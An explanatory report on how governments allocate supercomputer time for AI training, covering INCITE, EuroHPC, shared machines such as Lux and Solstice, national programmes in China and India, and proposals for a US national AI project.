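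Prelude 9B is the first official model from OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the training data covers 35 languages, though 80% of the mix is English, mathematics and code. The group has published the model, code, training logs and the data for the main part of training, but was still preparing the data for the final part. Prelude is a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

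Public machines also help produce training text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) used LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 in creating a trillion-token collection of text translated across 36 languages, some of which went into Prelude. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents a way to train language models entirely on synthetic text, also used MareNostrum 5, along with French public machines.

OpenEuroLLM's next model will be larger, and its website already describes a run with 32 billion parameters. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers* (2025) reports that the group received 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. That is more than the main Apertus run used, but GPT-4.5's final run took about 180 million, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. OpenEuroLLM also has to divide its hours among a family of models. Its coordinator, Jan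 Hajič, said in the project's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that getting enough computing for the final models was still a significant challenge.

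## Why is government computing capacity divided among many users?

Governments mostly build large computers to serve many branches of science, so they give each project a small share of a machine's time. A typical grant on the US government's Frontier would allow about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of AI training, less than 0.5% of what xAI used for Grok 4. Weapons work, regional politics and yearly budgets divide public capacity further. Division is only part of the reason governments don't train frontier models, because a run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly three years even if one project had all of Frontier.

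### How a project gets time on Frontier

The US Department of Energy opens two exascale machines, Frontier and Aurora, to outside scientists. They get time on them mainly through a yearly competition called INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). It began in 2004 with 10% of the computing time of the department's Office of Science, and now awards up to 60% of the time on both machines. Researchers from any country can apply, whether they work for a university, a company or a government laboratory.

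INCITE grants computing time in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. Each of Frontier's nodes has four AMD chips, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, so one node-hour on Frontier is four chip-hours. INCITE's call for 2027 proposals opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. INCITE expected most grants to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours and asked applicants who wanted more to justify it in detail. Projects can run for up to three years and are reviewed each year.

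An international panel of experts in the field judges each proposal's scientific merit and likely impact, while staff at the computing centres check that the team's software can use the machine well. A committee of the programme's manager and the centres' leaders then makes the awards, giving most weight to potential impact. The 2027 awards were due in November 2026 for work starting in January, more than six months after the proposal deadline.

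The 2026 round shows how widely the programme spreads its time. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre that runs Frontier, reports that 143 proposals asked for more than 141 million node-hours, or about a million each. The committee chose 75 of them. The list of awards from INCITE (2026) includes:

- 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier for calculations in particle physics
- 1 million on Frontier to simulate heat and water flow in deep geothermal wells
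- 840,000 on Frontier to study superconductors
- 510,000 on Aurora for a simulation of the universe with 35 trillion particles
- 400,000 on Frontier to model how cells repair DNA.

AI projects can win grants too. A University of Michigan team received 1 million node-hours on Aurora to build AI models for materials research, and a University of Chicago team received 550,000 to design proteins from written instructions. INCITE welcomes such projects but judges proposals on the scientific questions they would answer.

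A second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), allocates another 10–30% of the time. It favours projects tied to the Department of Energy's missions, such as energy and nuclear physics. For the year from July 2026, the department's *Call for Proposals* offered an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier. The previous year's competition supported 56 projects across the department's machines, according to ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora. Each centre's director can award the remaining time, at least 10%, in smaller grants. Teams often use these to test their software before applying to INCITE.

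If ALCC's 20 million node-hours are its full 30% share of Frontier's time, INCITE has about 40 million node-hours a year to give out on the machine, enough for about 40 grants of one million node-hours each.

In November and March, ALCC also takes back part of any unused time and gives it to other projects. That makes sense for a shared machine, but a team that spends months on experiments before one long training run could lose some of the time it was saving for that run.

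Companies can keep their results secret if they pay the full cost of the machine time. But the centres warn applicants that they can't guarantee data on their systems will be completely safe, which would matter to a developer whose finished model was worth billions of dollars.

### What a typical grant could train

Suppose one project had all of Frontier, with its 16-bit peak of about 14,600 H100s, for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

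14,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 1.3 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and a tenth of the compute used for Grok 4. A project with 5% of the machine over the same 100 days would get:

0.05 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens. Apertus has as many parameters but trained on 15 trillion.

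Five per cent of Frontier for 100 days is about 1.1 million node-hours, so the example is close in size to a real INCITE grant. ALCF lists a larger grant of 3 million node-hours at Oak Ridge for simulations of exploding stars. That much time on Frontier would provide about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for AI training, nearly the same as the Apertus run used.

A grant gives a team an amount of computing time rather than a fixed part of the machine. A team with a million node-hours could in principle use all of Frontier for about four days, which would finish the work sooner without increasing the total computation.

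The best-known test of a trillion-parameter model on Frontier reached 32% of peak speed, and using that figure would cut the totals by a fifth. However, the estimate of 14,600 H100-equivalents may be slightly low, because it is based on the 37,632 chips in ORNL's *Facts about Frontier*, while the newer user guide lists enough nodes for 39,424, about 5% more.

### How Europe, Britain and other US programmes grant time

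The EU's EuroHPC programme offers more access routes than INCITE, and many are faster. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes three for industry, mainly for small companies and start-ups. LUMI, the Finnish centre that hosts one of the machines, publishes the approval times. A separate call serves AI research and EU-funded projects, and IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists the grant sizes.

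| Route | Main users | Size of grant | Time to a decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Scientists in any country | Usually 500,000–2 million node-hours | About five months |
| ALCC | Projects tied to US energy missions | Small to medium | About four months |
| EuroHPC Playground | Beginners and small companies | Small | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small companies that know the machines | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days |
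| EuroHPC Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year | Two application dates a month |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Researchers and EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours, for six months | About a month |

Grants that give fast access are small. The main Apertus run used about 6 million GPU-hours, 120 times the Fast Lane limit. On a machine with four GPUs per node, even the largest AI for Science grant is 360,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the Apertus run.

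The Extreme Scale call offers bigger grants and had two application dates in 2026. According to LUMI, it covers four of Europe's largest machines and is open to every field of science, industry and the public sector. AI developers therefore compete with climate scientists and physicists for the largest grants, much as they do in INCITE. EuroHPC can also make exceptions, such as the 10 million GPU-hours it gave to the OpenEuroLLM group.

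The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is for researchers and teachers who lack computing for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a pilot in January 2024 that combines time on government machines with computing and other services donated by companies. The pilot provides access to many separate systems rather than a single machine.

In August 2026, the NSF added a $100 million programme of regional hubs, which will bring in state and local governments. The programme will start with 10 hubs and encourage them to connect with national AI resource centres (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). An even split would give each hub $10 million, enough to rent about 4.8 million chip-hours at the $2.10 per chip-hour assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This is somewhat less than Apertus used. The whole $100 million would cover about a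 quarter of GPT-4.5's final training run.

Britain's AI Research Resource has fewer, larger machines. The biggest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and a smaller one, Dawn, is in Cambridge. Researchers and small companies apply through calls that offer different amounts of computing time. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource at least 20-fold by 2030. Isambard-AI has the peak 16-bit performance of about 5,400 H100s, so a 20-fold expansion would bring the total to the equivalent of a little over 100,000 H100s, the size of a large company cluster in 2024.

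### Why governments divide the time

Most government supercomputers exist because scientists in many fields asked for them. A physicist simulating a fusion reactor and a chemist studying a catalyst each need a large machine, but only for part of the year. Sharing lets a government buy a better machine than any one user could afford. Using most of it to train one language model would leave little computing time for the other fields that helped justify the purchase.

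The selection rules also protect groups that might otherwise lose out. INCITE has a separate review panel for each discipline, so biologists don't have to convince physicists that their work matters. The programme sets aside 10% of its computing time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years, and 14 such projects won awards in 2026.

#### Nuclear weapons work

Some of the largest machines are not open to most scientists. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Frontier. The US government built it to help keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without test explosions, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. The United States stopped underground tests in 1992 and has relied heavily on simulation since.

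The Livermore laboratory (LLNL, 2024) says scientists from the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories will use the machine to maintain old warheads and develop two new ones, the W87-1 and the W93. They also plan to use it for AI, including assistants trained on classified data. Such an assistant could be valuable to the laboratories without being among the most capable models overall.

El Capitan was due to join a classified network in March 2025 (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*), which rules out ordinary outside users. It was therefore unavailable for an open national AI project unless the government was willing to interrupt weapons work. Livermore has a smaller companion system, Tuolumne, for unclassified research, but it is only about a tenth as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*.

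#### Countries and regions that want their own sites

A country that helps pay for a supercomputer usually wants a share of the computing time, and would prefer to host the machine. Local computing centres bring skilled jobs and give nearby universities and companies someone to ask for help. They also reduce a country's dependence on its neighbours.

Time on European machines is therefore divided first between the EU and the countries that host the machines or helped to pay for them, and the EU's share is then divided into separate grants. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* says that the EU body manages 35% of the time on its smaller machines and up to 50% on the larger ones that preceded JUPITER. The countries get the rest. LUMI, for example, belongs to a group of 11 countries, each of which can set its own priorities.

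Similar pressures affect American science funding. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, drew applications from all 50 states. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These are research awards rather than grants of machine time, but they show that a national AI programme can also be split into hundreds of projects.

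#### Yearly budgets

A company can borrow to build a larger cluster if it expects a better model to earn money. A science agency has to request its budget each year, as the NSF did in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), and AI chips are only one of many things it wants to fund. xAI's first Colossus cost more than ten times as much as the Frontier supercomputer, and an agency that bought a similar cluster would need more money to replace it within a few years to stay near the state of the art.

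Small programmes fit more easily into an agency's budget, and each produces results that the agency can show when it next asks for money. A single training run is riskier. If it fails, or if a company releases a better model first, the agency may have spent a very large sum for little result.

### National programmes outside the United States

The table gives the size of several public machines and programmes. H100-equivalents are at 16-bit precision.

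| Machine or programme | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 23,500 GH200 | 23,500 | Operating |
| LUMI, Finland | 11,912 MI250X | 4,600 | Operating |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 | Operating |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,824 A100 | 4,400 | Operating |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | Operating |
| LineShine, China | none (45,360 CPUs) | 11,000 | Operating |
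| IndiaAI Mission | over 38,000 of several types, at many sites | unknown | In use; count from late 2025 |
| EU gigafactories | about 100,000 at each of seven sites | depends on the chips | Planned |

The four EU machines have about 37,000 H100-equivalents in total, almost two-thirds of them in JUPITER. Many other research machines are much smaller. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 752 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips for Berzelius in Sweden and 352 for ASPIRE 2A in Singapore.

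#### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

An EU "AI factory" is a supercomputing centre that also offers training, data and technical help to companies and researchers. EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them, in 16 countries, by October 2025. Some use existing machines, such as LUMI and Leonardo, while others are getting new ones. The programme gives many countries a local centre, but no single site has nearly as much computing capacity as the largest company clusters.

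The gigafactories are supposed to be much larger. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each. The Commission has described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If these were as fast as H100s, one site could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 50 times the compute used for Apertus, and newer chips would perform considerably more.

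Such plans take a long time to become working machines. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a newsletter from an investment firm, tracks NVIDIA's Grace-Blackwell chips around the world. Under 5% of the chips in its records were in use, and about 80% were only announced. Mistral had already started up a cluster in France with 13,800 of the chips. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that company cluster has almost as much AI computing power as the four EU machines in the table combined.

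#### China

China's government is trying to connect its scattered computing centres into a national network rather than replace them with one huge site. Users would be able to buy computing time at many sites through the network. The government's "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, set up eight national hubs and encouraged companies to build data centres in western regions, where land and electricity are cheaper. Local governments had built more data centres than they could fill, and in 2025 the central government began working on ways to sell the spare capacity.

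A connected network can match small jobs to idle chips, but it isn't a single AI cluster, because the sites hold different chips and the links between them may be too slow for ordinary training methods. Chip counts for most of the hubs are not public. In Pilz and colleagues' data, China had 15% of AI computing in March 2025 and the United States had 75%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI data in which only three of the 60 largest AI data centres were in China. Those figures include company sites, so the government's own share is smaller.

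#### India

India's government rents most of its AI capacity instead of building a national supercomputer. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private suppliers provide the chips, and the government pays part of what researchers, start-ups and public bodies are charged to use them. The programme had more than 38,000 chips by late 2025, spread across many suppliers' data centres.

India's programme serves many small users but has also made some unusually large grants. In 2025, the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months, roughly a tenth of the programme's chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, ten times as much as 5% of Frontier could in 100 days.

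### Would fewer, larger projects be better?

No normal grant of public computing time is large enough to build a frontier model, so critics argue that dividing the time prevents governments from building one, however much they spend in total. But ending the division would not be enough either. If INCITE gave one team all of its roughly 40 million Frontier node-hours for a year, the team could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is less than a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Dozens of other projects would also lose their time on the machine.

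The critics have a better case if the goal is a good open model rather than the best model in the world. The Swiss team used up to 38% of Alps for Apertus, and a typical European AI grant could not have supported a run of that size. A government can give such a project the capacity it needs for a few months, then return it to other users. Projects like this would disrupt other users less at larger sites, such as the planned gigafactories.

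Defenders reply that a public machine is supposed to support many projects, and that a frontier model would duplicate something companies already sell. Researchers clearly want the time, since INCITE turned down almost half of the proposals it received for 2026. But nobody has tested whether many projects produce more science than one large model would, and the answer may change as AI gets better at research. If one model could help scientists in every field, training it might be worth more than the simulations it displaced, but scientists could also buy access to a company's model and keep their machine time.

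The defenders also argue that wide access lets more people check how AI systems behave. Such checks need far less computing than training does. A model with 70 billion parameters can run on two H100s, so a Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours on similar chips could keep one running for nearly three years. Many independent groups could test open models this way with the computing time used for a single training run. However, access to public machines doesn't let them look inside a model that a company keeps private. For that they would need the company's permission or a law requiring it to give them access.

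## Who gets what when governments and companies share a machine?

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first of the US government's new shared machines to open. Half of its computing time goes to government-backed research, and the other half is for paying users, including AMD, which designed the chips and helped fund the machine. Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would be about 25 times as large, but the partners have not published how they will divide it.

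### The Energy Department's model

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced new supercomputers, several of them in partnership with chip makers and cloud companies. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* calls the arrangement "shared investments and shared computing power". According to a department official in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides use the computing power. The official expected many more such deals.

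The four best-known machines follow this model to different degrees. The table gives H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision.

| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| Main companies | AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | AMD, HPE | NVIDIA, Oracle | NVIDIA, Oracle |
| AI chips | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD MI430 series, number unpublished | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell |
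| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | unknown | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Funding | AMD and the department invest jointly | Competitive government purchase | Shared, amounts unpublished | Shared, amounts unpublished |
| Division of time | Half for research, half for paying users | Unclear | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Status in late 2026 | Running | Delivery due in 2028, operation in 2029 | Planned | Planned, no delivery date |

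Discovery may not be a shared machine. The official who spoke to Reuters described the terms as if they covered both AMD machines, but the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) applied the new model only to Lux and is buying Discovery through its traditional competitive process.

The $1 billion reported for the AMD deal covers both machines and combines public and private money, so it is not the amount AMD is paying. The American Institute of Physics noted that none of the announcements gave the companies' share of the funding.

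### How Lux works

Lux is in the same computing centre as Frontier, and the centre's staff run Lux for the department. The laboratory presumably supplies the electricity too, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*.

AMD and the Department of Energy share the cost of Lux's hardware. Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced in *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) that Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. But Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noticed that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

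OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre, has published how time on Lux is divided. The machine provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, and each node has eight GPUs. That is equivalent to 400 nodes running all year, or about 80% of the machine's roughly 500 nodes. The rest presumably allows for maintenance and for nodes that run permanent services. Each half of those node-hours therefore equals about 1,600 GPUs in constant use, or 4,000 H100-equivalents.

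Half of the machine goes to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI. Public and private organisations can buy time on the other half at the department's standard rate for users who want to keep their results private. AMD will use some of this time to develop and test its products, and will offer some to new partners and help them get their software running well.

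A paid project can start in any month and last from six months to five years. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months, which is enough to run 400 nodes for 18 days or 40 nodes continuously. Buyers can run jobs of any size, up to almost the whole machine. The paid half provides 875,000 node-hours every six months, so at most five buyers can meet the minimum at once, and AMD will probably be one of them.

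Neither side has published the price per node-hour, how much of the paid half AMD will take, or how long the partnership will last. Lockwood believes AMD will buy its time at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. Whether AMD's investment counts towards those purchases is unclear. If it does, the investment is mostly an advance payment for computing, and the government gets a much worse deal than if AMD pays the full rate on top of it.

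#### How fast Lux arrived

The department expected Lux to open within about six months of the October 2025 announcement. By July 2026, AMD expected the first funded projects to start that October. Lux entered the TOP500 at No. 14 on 16 November with a LINPACK score of 0.221 exaflop/s, and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported four days later that it was live. Lux took nearly 13 months to open, about twice as long as planned but much less time than Discovery, which the department announced on the same day and expects to open in 2029.

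Lux's LINPACK score is a tenth of LineShine's, but the two machines are about equally powerful for AI. Lux has a peak of 20 exaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that Lux would have about three times the AI capacity of current supercomputers. If he meant Frontier, the claim is roughly right for Lux's peak 4-bit speed of 40 exaflop/s, but at 8 bits Lux is only about 1.4 times as fast.

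### Solstice and Equinox

The Argonne machines are further behind. In October 2025 the department said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* said it would be delivered in the first half of 2026. But in June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". Equinox was probably not running by 20 November, since Amir's article called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

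Argonne plans to put Equinox in its existing computing building and Solstice elsewhere on its campus. According to E&E News, the Department of Energy gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice. Lockwood wrote in notes on Solstice that it was unclear who was paying for it or exactly what research it was for. Verdict, a business news site, reported that companies would take part and contribute "use cases", but did not report how much of the machine they would get.

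It is also unclear who will run these machines. Lockwood thinks Equinox may be an Oracle "dedicated region", a section of Oracle's cloud installed on a customer's premises. Oracle normally operates such regions itself, so it might have more control over Equinox than AMD has over Lux.

Oracle also agreed to give the U.S. Department of Energy immediate access to AI computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. This meant researchers did not have to wait for the new hardware to benefit from the partnership. The announcement did not give the amount of computing.

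#### How large Solstice would be

Solstice and Equinox have a combined advertised speed of 2,200 exaflop/s, according to Particle News' *Nvidia and Oracle join DOE to build Solstice and Equinox AI supercomputers*. That is about a thousand times LineShine's official speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, but almost all of the difference comes from how the two speeds are calculated.

Dividing 2,200 exaflop/s by 110,000 chips gives 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. That matches NVIDIA's peak for its fastest early Blackwell chips with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, which frontier training doesn't seem to use. Without sparsity, the speed falls to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, it halves again:

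5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip

Solstice's 100,000 chips would equal about 250,000 H100s. If the partners split the machine in half, as at Oak Ridge, each would get the equivalent of 125,000. Colossus 2, the largest company site in late 2026, has the equivalent of about 1.475 million, so all of Solstice would have 17% of its computing capacity and a half share would have 8.5%.

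At the end of 2025, the largest company site had 470,000 H100-equivalents. Solstice would have been more than half as large had it been running then. If the largest sites keep growing at the same rate, every further seven months of delay could halve Solstice's size relative to theirs, unless the partners add chips or switch to newer ones.

Solstice would still be large enough to train a very capable model. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a half share could do this much computation in 100 days:

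125,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 1.7 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. According to an NVIDIA press release in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, on an Oracle cluster with more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is about the number planned for Solstice. OpenAI also used the cluster to serve the model, and the share needed for training is not public.

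Argonne intends to use the two machines to train what it calls "frontier models", by which it means models for open science. Building one would need most of the government's share for months, and the department has not said whether it would give any project that much.

### The Genesis Mission and its 24 agreements

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The programme combines AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Its goals include faster drug development, better power grids and faster design of weapons systems.

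On 18 December 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). They include four leading AI developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), chip makers such as AMD and NVIDIA, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle.

The announcement does not mention machine time for any of the organisations that signed agreements. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention to work together without committing either side to spend money. The organisations had either answered a request for information from the department or already had related projects with its laboratories. AMD has access to Lux through a separate deal. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask to buy time in the paid half of Lux, as could companies without an agreement.

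In the cases with published details, companies provide computing to researchers. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft offered the Genesis Mission $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, which it calls a "mere drop in the bucket". At $2.10 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, $40 million would buy about 19 million hours on an H100, three times what the main training run for the Swiss model Apertus used.

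The programme has grown well beyond the original 24. In May 2026 the department created a consortium. By July it had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. That month the department chose its first 278 research projects, and the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. Joining the consortium does not give members machine time either.

### What these machines add and what they displace

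#### Capacity for science

Lux gives scientists a useful but modest amount of extra AI computing. If the Genesis Mission used its entire half of Lux for training at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. An even split among the programme's 297 projects would give each about 5,900 node-hours a year, or 47,000 GPU-hours. Some projects will use other machines or need no large computer, so those that use Lux may get more.

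The gain is much smaller for simulation, because Lux's 64-bit peak is less than a sixth of Frontier's. Researchers can run a simulation on Frontier and then train an AI model on the results with Lux. Both machines can use the same storage system, so nobody has to copy the data to another site.

Half of Solstice would add much more: 125,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the AI capacity of El Capitan, the US government's strongest existing machine in the records.

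How much of this capacity is additional depends on what the department would have bought otherwise. Science gains if the companies' money pays for chips that Congress would not have funded, but part of that gain is lost if the department pays for its share by delaying an ordinary supercomputer. The published figures don't separate public money from private, so they can't be used to work out how much of the capacity is additional.

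#### Capacity for the companies

AMD probably gains more from Lux in engineering than in raw computing. The paid half amounts to about 4,000 H100-equivalents, which is tiny compared with a large company site. But AMD can test its chips, networking and software on thousands of GPUs at once, alongside demanding users. This testing could matter a good deal, since the AMD version of one software package made training on Frontier up to 30% faster. Better AMD software would give AI developers another supplier.

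A half share of Solstice, 125,000 H100-equivalents, would be more substantial. It would equal about 12% of the capacity at Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. That wouldn't change the ranking of the largest developers, but a smaller developer could benefit much more, because the share is larger than the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. Whether Oracle and NVIDIA could rent their share to an AI developer is one of the unpublished terms.

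Companies may value the site as much as the machine. New data centres can wait years for a grid connection, and a national laboratory already has land, security and experience with large electrical loads. Argonne linked the announcement to an executive order that speeds up federal permits for data centres. If a laboratory can provide power sooner than a commercial site, a company might accept a smaller share of the computing.

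#### Chips and power for other buyers

While factories are selling all the chips they can make, every chip in a shared machine is one that another buyer can't have. The amounts are small so far. Together, Lux, Equinox and Solstice would have about 285,000 H100-equivalents, less than 8% of the combined 2026 capacity of four company sites: Colossus 2, Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites. Lux accounts for only 10,000 of those H100-equivalents, and it uses AMD chips, which most leading developers rely on less than NVIDIA's or Google's.

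There is stronger evidence that companies are diverting hardware from governments than the reverse. Shilov reported in November 2026 that traditional supercomputers were becoming a lower priority as the big cloud companies bought more hardware for AI, so company demand may be making it harder for governments to get chips. That could help explain why the department wants chip makers and cloud companies as partners, although it has given speed as its main reason.

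Power is harder to assess. Solstice would need about 375 megawatts at the first Colossus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Blackwell chips do more arithmetic per watt than H100s, so the real figure should be lower, but probably still well over 100 megawatts. The partners have not published a power plan. If Argonne drew that much from the local grid, other large customers nearby might have to wait longer for power. The effect would be smaller if the partners built new generation for Solstice.

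### Criticisms of procurement and access

The most basic problem is that the terms aren't public. Lux did not go through the competitive process that the department is using for Discovery. Without rival bids or a published price, outsiders can't judge whether half the machine is a fair return on the public money, and they can judge even less about Solstice.

The department responds that its new model of joint investment cuts a process that used to take years to a matter of months. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the Argonne partnership a "commonsense approach". Lux supports the claim about speed even though it opened late, but Equinox so far doesn't, since it has missed its first delivery date. Speed also doesn't explain why the terms have to stay private after a deal is signed.

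Public funding may not be faster or simpler. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its own new machines, it said they were "contingent upon the availability of appropriations", according to AIP, meaning Congress still had to provide the money.

Small users could object to the minimum purchase on Lux, which is equivalent to 1.4 million GPU-hours per six months. That is 28 times the most that a small European company can get through the EU's Fast Lane grants. OLCF argues that Lux is unusually flexible because buyers can use thousands of GPUs without a long reservation. That helps a company that needs a short, large run, but a start-up that needs 50 GPUs would do better with an ordinary cloud provider. Researchers with little money have to get time on Lux through the Genesis Mission.

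#### Dependence on suppliers

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a wider concern about competition in an April 2026 letter to Wright and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Four months earlier, NVIDIA had bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm, which decides which job runs next and on which nodes. More than 60% of the world's most powerful supercomputers use Slurm.

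Warren warned that NVIDIA could gain leverage over the performance of machines that use rivals' chips. Her letter urged both departments to preserve competition as they invest in new supercomputers, because dominant firms could otherwise raise prices. The letter did not criticize the sharing deals themselves, but both issues arise with Lux. AMD helped to pay for Lux, and NVIDIA, AMD's main competitor, now owns the company behind one of the two systems that schedule work on it.

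The danger may be limited, because NVIDIA has said it will continue to distribute Slurm, and Lux also uses Kubernetes, a scheduling system that NVIDIA doesn't control. The Department of Energy does not appear to have answered Warren in public. It had earlier promised that anything produced for the Genesis Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it would not depend on one company's chips. That promise covers the programme's products but not the software that runs the machines.

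### Europe's alternative: governments share, suppliers sell

The EU shares large computers among governments and pays companies to build them. In September 2026 its supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, chose the French manufacturer Bull to lead a €387 million contract for the LUMI-AI supercomputer (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). It was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company.

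If LUMI-AI follows the rules for the existing LUMI machine, the EU and the participating countries will divide its computing time between them. Companies can apply for some of that time, but a supplier doesn't get a reserved share for providing the hardware.

The published contract price makes the cost to the public much clearer, and the governments keep control of all the computing. But they have to find all the money themselves, which limits the size of the machine. €387 million is well under a tenth of the roughly $7 billion cost of the hardware for xAI's first Colossus. If the partners build Solstice, it could be much larger than a machine bought on that budget, but the public's share of it is still unknown.

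## Could one government project gather enough hardware to lead?

The US government could probably gather enough hardware to lead if it took over companies' chips or made chip makers fill its orders first. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that a national project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. That is about 18 times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest company site in late 2026. Other governments could gather much less hardware. By late 2026, no government had begun pooling companies' chips in this way.

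### The proposals

#### A US national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

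The idea of a single government AI project was already familiar in Silicon Valley when an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and data centre executives, and warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a successful project would probably have to stop everyone else from building the same thing, by absorbing friendly developers and blocking hostile ones.

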